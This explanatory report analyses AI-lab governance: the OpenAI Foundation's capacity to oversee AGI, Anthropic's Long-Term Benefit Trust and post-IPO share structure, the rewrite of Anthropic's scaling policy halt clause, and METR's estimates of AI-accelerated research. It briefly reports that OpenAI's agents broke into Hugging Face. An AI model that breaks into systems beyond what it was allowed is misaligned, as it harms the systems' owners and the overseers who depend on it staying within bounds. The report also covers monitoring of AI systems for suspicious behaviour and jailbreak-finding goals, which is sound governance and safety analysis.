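Suppose the Foundation's board concluded that one of OpenAI's internal models was an AGI and that the Foundation should govern it. Even if the Foundation still had the legal right to do so, it would need to be able to run its own tests, give orders that the company would follow, and keep the system working if many staff objected.

Oversight would need a budget that did not depend on the company's approval. A technical staff of 100 people at $1 million each would cost $100 million a year, less than 0.1% of the value of the Foundation's stake in OpenAI. The harder problem is that most of the Foundation's wealth is in OpenAI shares, so halting an important model could sharply reduce its funds. Setting aside cash in advance would at least protect the oversight budget.

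The Foundation's warrant for more shares could also influence its decisions. Not For Private Gain interpreted the warrant as requiring a tenfold rise in OpenAI's value within 15 years, and raised the concern that this would lead the committee to favour speed over caution. OpenAI describes the test as coming after 15 years, which gives less reason to hurry, but the Foundation would still profit from rapid growth.

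The Foundation would need access to internal versions of the models as well as those ready for release, because the most important decisions about an AGI may come before anyone outside the company has used it. The memorandum entitles the Foundation to models and research that it "reasonably requires". This is a good basis for testing the models, but to govern an AGI the Foundation would also need control over who could copy or run it, and over the computers it ran on. The company normally arranges its own computing power, so the Foundation would need suppliers to agree in advance to follow its instructions in an emergency.

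The Foundation would also need technical staff who work only for it. Not For Private Gain called it unrealistic for part-time directors to oversee thousands of employees by themselves, and asked for full-time staff and outside experts. The Foundation can borrow OpenAI's employees, who know the systems best, but they may own shares in the company and expect to return to their old jobs. That would make it very hard for them to recommend shutting down OpenAI's most valuable product.

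The directors face a similar conflict. Those who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties to each, but the company's chief compliance officer helps outside lawyers provide it. Separating the boards further would probably help more than improving the training. On a board of eleven, six directors with no seat on the company's board could outvote the rest, but the Foundation appears to have only two. The Foundation's board could fix this without investors' permission by appointing new directors or removing some of its current ones from the company's board.

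## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to keep its overseers separate from its management by letting an outside body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, choose most of its directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company. Directors they had chosen briefly formed a majority of the board in 2026. But since Anthropic listed its shares that November, the trustees appear to need the founders' consent to choose the director who would restore that majority.

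### What the trustees can do

Anthropic's directors must weigh investors' interests alongside a public purpose, which is the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity". A board elected only by investors would have an obvious reason to favour them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to have incentives to strike this balance well at "key junctures", when its decisions could have consequences far beyond Anthropic.

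Anthropic created a class of shares, Class T, which only the Trust can hold. Class T lets the trustees elect and remove certain directors, but it carries no right to the company's profits, and the trustees cannot sell it. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors, so neither investors nor managers appoint them, at least under the rules Anthropic has made public.

The trustees also advise the board and the company's leaders. When former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke joined, Anthropic called the Trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI". But the company said in its stock market filing that the trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to Popular AI's *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (2026).

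The Trust may have some more direct powers. It can block important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed, according to Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal report. In *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), the LessWrong user loops found a weaker provision in the company's certificate of incorporation, which required Anthropic to notify the Trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model or a majority of its shares. loops presumed the notice would give the Trust time to stop the action through the directors it had chosen.

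### A handover without an AGI trigger

According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the Trust would first elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company reached funding milestones. Anthropic expected the Trust to be able to elect this majority by 2027.

The handover to the trustees depended on a date or a funding total, which almost anyone can check, so nobody had to decide whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI and Microsoft, by contrast, spent months bargaining over who would verify AGI. Anthropic's managers also could not postpone the handover by declining to call a model AGI. The trustees could get some practice at choosing directors before the most important decisions came up.

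The Trust gains no new powers when AI becomes transformative. OpenAI's nonprofit, by contrast, once had the right to govern AGI itself. If Anthropic builds AGI, its trustees will still only choose directors and give advice, and those directors will still have to weigh stockholders' interests.

The schedule for giving the trustees more board seats to fill could also have been too slow. If Anthropic had built transformative AI soon after it set up the Trust, the trustees would have chosen only one of five directors.

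A schedule also gives people who might lose power plenty of time to renegotiate. In September 2026, five months after the Trust's appointees became a majority, Anthropic was asking shareholders to give its founders collective control of most corporate votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. This may have had little to do with the Trust, since technology founders often seek such control before a listing. Fifteen of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

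### The trustees and their directors

Four of the Trust's five seats were filled as of late October 2026. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Richard Fontaine heads the Center for a New American Security, a national security think tank. Bernanke joined in the summer and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, in October.

Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that the fifth seat had been empty since August, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might want to work at Anthropic has a reason not to antagonize its managers, even without owning shares, though nothing suggests that the prospect of this job influenced Cuéllar as a trustee. A waiting period between the two roles would reduce this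 conflict of interest.

The Trust's appointees became a majority of Anthropic's board in April 2026, when the company announced that the Trust had chosen Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis. They then held four of the seven seats. One of them, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the Trust had not replaced him by October 7, according to loops.

That left three directors on each side. The Trust had chosen Narasimhan, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings and Chris Liddell, a former Trump White House official. Stockholders had elected Dario Amodei, Yasmin Razavi and Amodei's sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and board chair. As chief executive, Dario Amodei could normally break a tied vote. The Trust still had the right to fill a majority of the seats, but between April and early October its appointees had outnumbered the other directors for less than seven weeks.

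### What changed when Anthropic went public

Anthropic filed its S-1, the registration statement for a public listing, on October 26 and amended it on November 2. Its shares began trading on Nasdaq on November 19 and opened 34% above the offer price, according to Euronews' *Anthropic shares open 34% above IPO price in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) set out five classes of stock for the listed company.

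| Class | Main holders | Voting rights | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and founders | Together, 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Trust | Electing and removing Class T directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

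The founders' single Class F share gives them control over the directors whom the Trust does not choose. Issuing new shares cannot dilute that control. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to vote, the share's votes are divided in the same proportions as the Class A holders' votes.

Unlike the Trust's share, which has no expiry date, the Class F share expires once the founders' company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. But successors can also count towards the three, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'* (2026), which carried a Reuters report on a draft of the filing. The founders' control could therefore outlast most of their careers.

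The most important question for the Trust is who controls the seventh seat on the board. The Trust elects only three directors outright, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. It nominates a fourth, but the board's nominating committee must consent before anyone can appoint or remove that director. Ortutay reported that the founders were expected to control the committee. Other descriptions are less specific. According to the S-1's cover, the Trust "generally has the authority" to elect and remove the Class T directors, who make up a majority of the board, and the Reuters report simply counted four seats as the Trust's.

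Nasdaq normally requires companies to have an independent nominating committee. Anthropic is exempt because the Trust's right to choose a majority of directors makes it a "controlled company", and it has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on the committee, as described in KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). Amodei can therefore help decide whether the Trust can fill the seat that would complete its majority.

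If the trustees concluded that a new model was too dangerous to release and Dario Amodei disagreed, they could not order him to hold it back. They could urge the board to do so, and replace any of their three directors who refused. If the three directors controlled by the founders' share supported the release, the seventh director would have the deciding vote. Neither side could be sure of that vote, and the Trust could not remove the seventh director alone.

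An empty seventh seat could be much better for the founders. If the old tie-breaking rule survived the listing, a three-to-three vote would let Dario Amodei release the model. The nominating committee could then help him by withholding its consent to new nominees.

In the S-1, Anthropic warned investors that its governance might lead to decisions that hurt its finances, even in the long run, and lower the value of their shares. Companies have good legal reasons to list every risk, so the warning is weak evidence that Anthropic expects to sacrifice much profit. But if it does make that sacrifice, people who bought shares after reading the warning will find it harder to argue that Anthropic misled them.

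### Who can change the Trust

Anthropic's 2023 design for the Trust let a supermajority of stockholders amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent, with the required supermajority rising over time. If the threshold were 60%, a few large investors might be able to overturn the Trust, while at 95%, any group with more than 5% of the votes could block an amendment.

*Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticized Anthropic for not publishing such details. The certificate of incorporation that loops examined in October 2026 did not contain the override either. It allowed Class T shares to be converted into ordinary shares only with the Trust's consent and a supermajority of several classes of stock. loops concluded that any way to dismantle the Trust without its consent must be in the trust agreement, which was still not public.

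There is a reasonable case for some kind of override. The trustees choose their own successors, so without an override nobody could correct a Trust that had become incompetent or corrupt. But outsiders can't judge how independent the Trust is unless they know who can use the override and how easily.

Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees could together overrule the Trust. If so, the Trust is now safer from outside investors than its early critics feared, because Amazon and Google mostly hold non-voting shares and public shareholders cannot outvote the founders. The main threat to the Trust would come from the founders, if they could win employees' support.

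The need for employees' support is a real check, but its strength depends on the dispute. Employees who joined Anthropic because they worry about AI might defend the Trust against a founder who wanted to cut corners. But they might also own valuable shares and trust the founders more than trustees they have never met. In 2023, most OpenAI employees sided with the chief executive against the board.

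The S-1 also covers the possibility that someone who does not share Anthropic's mission gains control of the Class T stock. Directors would still have to follow the provisions on the company's public benefit purpose. This protection is much weaker than the Trust, because the new holder could choose directors with a very different idea of what benefits humanity.

### Whether choosing directors is enough

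The Trust has never visibly overruled Anthropic's management. According to the Effective Altruism Forum post, Anthropic had not shown that the Trust could do anything stockholders disliked.

The best defence of the Trust is that it was not meant to make Anthropic's decisions. Managers are unlikely to propose something they expect the board to reject, so a board can influence them without voting against them. If the Trust chooses independent directors, its influence might be large but almost invisible, though outsiders would then find it hard to tell whether the Trust had any power at all.

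Narasimhan and Liddell, both chosen by the Trust, were the only members of the board's safety and risk committee when Anthropic filed its S-1. That committee is the one most relevant to the Trust's purpose. But the Trust's three directors are best known for running companies or working in government, and none of the four trustees comes from AI safety research. Mowshowitz called the Trust "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". This seems fair, though experienced executives may be better than researchers at standing up to a chief executive.

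The months-long vacancy supports the critics more than the lack of public conflict does. The Trust's main power is the right to choose a majority of directors, and the Trust had not fully used it between May and early October. Finding a good director can take time, and an unpublished voting agreement may have limited the Trust's choices. But by waiting until after the listing, the trustees would have risked needing the founders' consent for an appointment they might previously have made alone.

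Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at the University of California, Berkeley, told Ortutay that trustees who disagreed with the directors would have to remove them, and "may not be able to remove a majority". This makes the Trust poorly suited to an emergency. If Anthropic planned to release a dangerous model within a week, the trustees would have to identify the problem, replace directors who disagreed, and win a fourth vote before the release. They could do more about a gradual change, such as a board that approved slightly riskier releases every year.

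### Decisions that would test the Trust

Anthropic's past restraint is weak evidence of how much power the Trust has. The company limited access to Mythos Preview, a model with strong cybersecurity skills, and says it chose not to build image and video generators so that it could concentrate on research and safety. Its founders appear to have supported these decisions. The Trust's power can only be tested when the trustees and founders disagree, preferably with a lot of money at stake.

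Several decisions would qualify:

- The Trust nominates a seventh director who has publicly criticized Anthropic's approach to safety. If the nominating committee refuses to consent, the founders have prevented the Trust from completing its majority. An easily accepted nominee would reveal much less.
- The Trust removes one of its directors for supporting management on a safety question. This would show that it is willing to use its main power, even if the new director then lost the vote.
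- The board delays a profitable model against Dario Amodei's wishes, or rejects a change to the company's safety policy that he wants. The Trust also has a role in approving such changes.
- Another company offers a very high price for Anthropic or for a copy of its best model, and the founders want to accept. The Trust's directors could argue that the buyer would use the technology badly. Gadinis compared this kind of conflict to Twitter's sale to Elon Musk, in which he said Twitter's directors had to put the price above any doubts about the buyer.
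- The founders ask employees to help them overrule the Trust. If the employees refused, the Trust would have survived the most serious challenge available under Mowshowitz's reading of the rules.

Outsiders would probably learn about only some of these tests. A listed company has to disclose changes to its board, and Gadinis expects investors' questions to bring out more information. But if the committee discouraged a nominee in private, or a director persuaded Dario Amodei to delay a model before any vote, the public might never find out.

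## Anthropic's promise to pause and what replaced it

Until February 2026, Anthropic's safety policy contained the company's best-known promise, to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. Anthropic then replaced that promise with plans, regular reports and much narrower conditions for delay. Its board approves changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. Less than nine months after the change, Anthropic announced that it had met the policy's threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, but the new policy did not require it to pause.

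### What the halt clause required

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the original as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risks acceptable.

The policy was built around AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. By 2025 each level was a set of safeguards against misuse and theft, and a model needed the next set once its abilities reached a stated threshold. ASL-2 was the default. A model needed ASL-3 if, for example, it could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a biological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic defined these two levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

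Version 2.2, which was in force from May 2025 until the rewrite, set out what Anthropic would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that it could not put in place immediately:

- It could use interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or moving its weights to an isolated network.
- If no interim measure was good enough, it would withdraw the model and offer a weaker one. If the problem was security, it would delete the weights.
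- It would not train another model that was equally or more capable. If a model caught up during training, "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

The pause was narrower than people often assumed. Only a gap in security could trigger it, so Anthropic could keep training a model whose protections against misuse were not ready, as long as it did not release the model. The detailed procedure also covered only ASL-3. Anthropic promised to describe the safeguards needed for more dangerous models before training or deploying one.

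The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decided whether the safeguards were good enough. A footnote also allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to regulate them.

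### Nine versions in three years

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records every revision.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | First policy |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Replaced fixed tests with a duty to show that models were well below each threshold; full assessments every six months instead of three |
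| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Split the AI research threshold in two; dropped a promise to define the next level's tests by the time Anthropic built models at the current level |
| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | No longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Replaced the halt clause |
| 3.1 | April 2, 2026 | Clarified the research threshold; stated that Anthropic remains free to pause |
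| 3.2 | April 29, 2026 | Let the Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
| 3.3 | May 26, 2026 | Revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 8, 2026 | Revised the research threshold again; required Anthropic to show unredacted reports to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff |

Version 3.4 was still the latest in early November 2026, when *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) used it to judge whether Anthropic had met the research threshold.

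Anthropic was loosening parts of the policy well before 2026. In May 2025, it removed sophisticated insiders from the threats that its ASL-3 safeguards had to stop. It argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of people getting round a model's protections, and that few employees would be able to steal a model. This may well be correct, but Anthropic narrowed the requirement in the same month that it activated those safeguards for the first time.

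### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Anthropic (2026) explained its reasons in a post that accompanied version 3.0. It said the old policy had pushed it to build better classifiers, which screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. It also noted that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar policies within months of the first version.

But Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed one of its thresholds, the company could use the evidence to persuade governments and rivals to adopt safeguards of their own. In practice the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, which was also inconclusive. Such studies take so long that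 more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

The US government had meanwhile turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also feared that a single company could not reach the higher safety levels. Its example was SL5, a security standard from the research organization RAND meant to stop the most capable state hackers. RAND had called it "currently not possible".

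The SL5 example is weaker than it looks because, for AI that automates research, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly in line with SL4, one level lower. SL4 may also be too hard for a single company, but the impossibility of SL5 does not show that.

Anthropic could have kept the halt clause and defined the higher levels so loosely that it would always meet them. It rejected this option because doing so would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Anthropic deserves credit for choosing the rewrite, which many people noticed, when few outsiders would have noticed a vague definition of ASL-4.

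### Plans, goals and reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) lists several dangerous abilities and, for each, describes what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals and what the whole industry should do. Anthropic wrote of the industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

The recommendations are much more demanding. Once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to make a strong argument that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own, and that neither a state-backed team nor a malicious insider, even the chief executive, could use or steal them to cause one. Anthropic's own plan for the same threshold consists of research, monitoring, testing and reporting.

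Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap of non-binding goals and promises to grade its progress on them openly. In February 2026 it set a goal of getting better at finding jailbreaks, which are ways to get round a model's safeguards, than all the outsiders in its bug bounty programme combined. It had "moderate confidence" that it would do this by January 2027. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the goal in October, after comparing an automated system with several months of bug bounty results. This is some evidence that a non-binding goal can produce useful work. But Anthropic chose the goal, designed the test and judged the result, and it could have kept releasing models if it had failed.

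Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report that explains whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer normally approve it. If a decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other companies' AI would create much of the risk anyway, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. This gives the trustees a more direct say than their right to choose directors. But the policy doesn't specify what happens if they refuse, and the people making the decision have considerable influence over how the report justifies it.

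Anthropic must get outside review of a report when it covers a model past the research threshold and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and they see the report with almost no redactions. They can publish criticism as long as they protect confidential information.

In an early review, METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, examined what Anthropic's February report said about automated research and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how its models were being used, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed the questions. Anthropic has to let reviewers publish such findings, but the policy does not require it to act on them.

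### When Anthropic would still delay a model

An appendix on competitors contains what remains of the halt clause. The appendix's *competitor-contingent commitments* bind Anthropic only when its rivals are in a particular position. In the appendix, a "highly capable" model is one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the research threshold.

| Situation | What must be true | What Anthropic promises |
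|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is ahead | It has developed a highly capable model or will imminently do so, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon develop one | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All close rivals are careful | It has strong evidence that every competitor that has developed a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | To match or exceed those rivals' overall reduction of risk, as far as it can judge, and delay as needed until it does |
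| A rival has a better safeguard | It has strong evidence that the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own and that it could match it at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic has not promised to delay its own model, however dangerous, if it isn't clearly ahead and its rivals aren't all careful. This would be the case if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were all within a few months of building a highly capable model, and OpenAI or Google was careless. That is probably the most dangerous of the plausible situations, and it is also fairly likely.

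Anthropic can also go ahead by default. It must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its rivals, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. If its rivals keep disclosing as little as they do now, Anthropic may never have enough evidence to trigger either promise to delay.

When Anthropic is ahead, the length of any delay depends on the size of its lead. If it were eight months ahead and needed a year to make a model safe, it could resume development before the model was safe. A two-month lead might not count as significant, and even if it did, it would allow almost no delay.

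Some readers of version 3.0 wondered whether Anthropic could pause in other circumstances. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could, and version 3.4 adds that it "would strongly consider" doing so. But Anthropic was always free to pause, and the old clause was valuable because it created an obligation to pause.

### The threshold for automated research

The research threshold is meant to mark the start of *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases.

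In one, Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers for no more than five times what those employees cost. If they cost $1 billion a year, models that could do all their work for $5 billion a year would qualify.

In the other, Anthropic observes or expects that AI is progressing at twice the normal rate. This means double both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, and not just extra staff or computing power, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. Anthropic must also think that the trend, if it continues, is likely to lead to further acceleration.

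In the policy's example of doubled progress, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and their algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined 9-fold gain. Two normal years produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so progress has doubled if that gain comes in a single year. This is a much higher bar than doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the work does not necessarily produce twice the progress.

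Anthropic has revised the definition several times. Version 2.2 used the average pace from 2018 to 2024, which Anthropic estimated at 35-fold a year, so the threshold was a gain of roughly 1,000-fold. Version 3.0 kept the same period but was unclear about whether more productive researchers would be enough to meet the threshold, and version 3.1 specified that they would not. Version 3.4 also excluded cases in which AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow progress, leaving the overall pace unchanged.

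These changes are defensible because the threshold is meant to detect a runaway process, not a steady pace. But Anthropic wrote the definition, revised it twice within five months of the rewrite, and decides when it applies.

### How fast Anthropic was moving

Anthropic told the public in its August 2026 Risk Report that AI was accelerating its progress by less than a factor of 2. In the private version, however, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall", according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated from figures in the private report that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

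METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner noted that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking they had not.

METR also did a larger study of its own. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from August to October, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

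METR concluded in November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. It publicly based this conclusion on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The table applies METR's estimates to the policy's 9-fold example to show how much the estimates differ.

| Estimate | Pace compared with before | Yearly gain if the normal gain is 9-fold |
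|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's threshold | 2.0 times | 81-fold |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times | 65-fold |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 times | 27-fold to 470-fold |
| Other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times | 11-fold to 585-fold |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times | 22-fold |

METR had no settled explanation for why the last estimate was lower. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to the tests than its rivals do.

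METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. According to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025. Much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work could be slower. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models.

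Readers can check only part of the argument. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did this because the information could accelerate other developers. That is a good reason to keep research methods secret, but the redactions also prevent the people who most need to judge the threshold independently from doing so.

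According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), someone who looked only at released models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that argument much harder to defend.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. That is a reasonable reading, but the main estimate is slightly below 2, and the uncertainty is large enough that the measurements alone could support either answer.

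### The announcement of November 10

Anthropic revised its account twice in the filings for its stock market listing. On October 26, it warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2, it admitted that this had already happened and added that it "may imminently meet" the research threshold. On November 10, Zinner reported, it announced that it had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and the models it expected to build rather than on its current models.

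The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold by itself, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy allows Anthropic to act on progress it expects. This rule is sensible because test scores lag behind the research that produces them.

The announcement is also almost impossible to check, because Anthropic did not say which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who wasn't reading an investor document could easily have missed it.

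Still, Anthropic did declare that it had met its own threshold, even though the evidence at the time would have allowed it to wait. This counts in its favour, but Anthropic gave up fairly little by making the declaration, because it did not have to stop anything as a result.

### What the policy required next

Under version 3.4, Anthropic's plan once it meets the research threshold is to:

- carry out ambitious research projects on security;
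- keep central records of all critical AI development, and use AI to search them for security threats and suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems;
- test Claude's behaviour systematically, partly by studying the model's internal workings;
- find jailbreaks better than its bug bounty participants can;
- report on all of this, with review by at least one qualified outsider.

Anthropic had already launched its security projects by April and finished its work on jailbreaks in October. Its next Risk Report is due by February 2027, six months after the last one.

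The policy required a delay only if one of its two conditions about competitors applied, and probably neither did. To count as ahead, Anthropic would have needed clear evidence that no rival would soon build a highly capable model, but two months earlier OpenAI's president had said he believed his company had reached AGI. The other condition required strong evidence that every close rival had catastrophic risk under control, which would have been hard to find after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

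Anthropic could also argue that the conditions will not apply until it has built, or is about to build, a particular model that meets the threshold. The conditions depend on a highly capable *model*, whereas Anthropic announced that its overall pace of progress had met the threshold.

Anthropic told investors that it was "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. It announced a delay to its next training run on November 30, but the policy does not appear to have required one.

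Version 2.2 was much stricter about dramatic acceleration. A model that met its threshold needed at least ASL-4 security, which was meant to stop state-level adversaries from stealing the weights. The November finding might not have met that threshold, which used a different baseline. If it had, Anthropic would have had to secure the model, invoke the footnote about careless rivals, amend the policy or stop. Version 3.4 instead makes security against the strongest states a recommendation to the industry.

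### Whether Anthropic broke its promise

Critics argue that people inside and outside Anthropic had good reason to treat the pause as a firm commitment. Mowshowitz complained in February that many of them had relied on it when making important decisions. Version 2.2 supports the critics' argument. In it, Anthropic wrote that it "will" pause, promised to prepare internal stakeholders for the possibility, and planned exercises to make sure it was ready. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) also described the first version as a promise to stop.

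Anthropic can reply that it never gave up the right to change the policy. Version 2.2 described how the board could amend the policy and said that Anthropic might lower its requirements in response to a careless rival. A reader who knew both provisions should not have expected Anthropic to pause under all circumstances. Anthropic also published the new version, and explained the change before it had to decide whether to pause at a higher safety level.

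So Anthropic probably did not breach the policy by rewriting it, but it withdrew a promise that people had reasonably relied on. The rewrite also went further than the footnote would have allowed. The footnote concerned a rival that was passing a threshold without adequate safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic did not invoke it in February, and wrote that the situation it feared, in which one careful developer pauses while others race ahead, had "not yet arisen".

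The timing fits the problem of time inconsistency. On February 10, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic reported that it was becoming hard to rule out that its models could do the work of an entry-level researcher. Crossing that lower threshold would not have forced a pause by itself, because it required only ASL-3 security and a written argument that the risks were acceptable. But the report was a sign that the more demanding threshold might be close. A charitable explanation is that Anthropic knew far more in 2026 than in 2023 about what its promise would involve. Both explanations can be true, and outsiders have no good way to tell how much each contributed.

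### Whether pausing alone would make the world less safe

Anthropic's main argument for the change is that a careful company may do harm by pausing alone. If its rivals continued, the developers with the weakest safeguards would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

This could be right, but it depends on how dangerous the careful company's models are. Suppose two rivals are each building a model with a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and the risks are independent. If Anthropic's model has only a 1% risk, pausing makes the world less safe if it raises each rival's risk above about 10.5%. Losing Anthropic's safety research might easily do that. If Anthropic's model also has a 10% risk, pausing makes the world less safe only if it raises each rival's risk above about 14.6%.

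The argument is therefore strongest when Anthropic's safeguards are good and much weaker when they are inadequate, which is the only situation where the halt clause applied.

Anthropic's argument is a good reason not to promise an indefinite pause, but a poor reason to drop a short one. A company that stopped training for three months could continue to study its existing models, and would probably still be close enough to the frontier for its research to be useful. If it had to wait for security that no private firm can achieve, it might never catch up.

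Anthropic's presence at the frontier may also push its rivals to move faster, and leaks of its discoveries can help them. Anthropic evidently takes this seriously, since it redacted METR's report to avoid accelerating other developers. A fair estimate of a pause's effects has to include any slowdown among rivals as well as the lost safety research.

The old policy already had an exception for careless rivals, so the important change in version 3.0 was to the default. Before, Anthropic had to pause unless it could point to a rival that made pausing futile. Now it can continue unless it has good evidence that its rivals are careful or far behind. One argument for the new default is that Anthropic might have used the exception so soon that the old promise would have been misleading. But to use the exception, Anthropic would at least have had to identify the rival and defend its decision publicly.

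Every leading company can use the same argument. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each believe the other two would carry on, none of them will stop, even if all three would prefer a joint pause. Anthropic's conditions do little to change this, because Anthropic promises to match its rivals' caution only after they have shown it.

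## Halt clauses at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Anthropic's main rivals have also promised to stop in some circumstances. They made their broadest promise at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where they agreed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its severe risks below a threshold. Each company then chose its own threshold. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced work twice in 2026, but largely because of incidents that its thresholds did not cover.

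### The Seoul commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the first sixteen signatories. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute, xAI and Zhipu.ai. More had joined by February 2025, according to the British government's page of the same title (2024).

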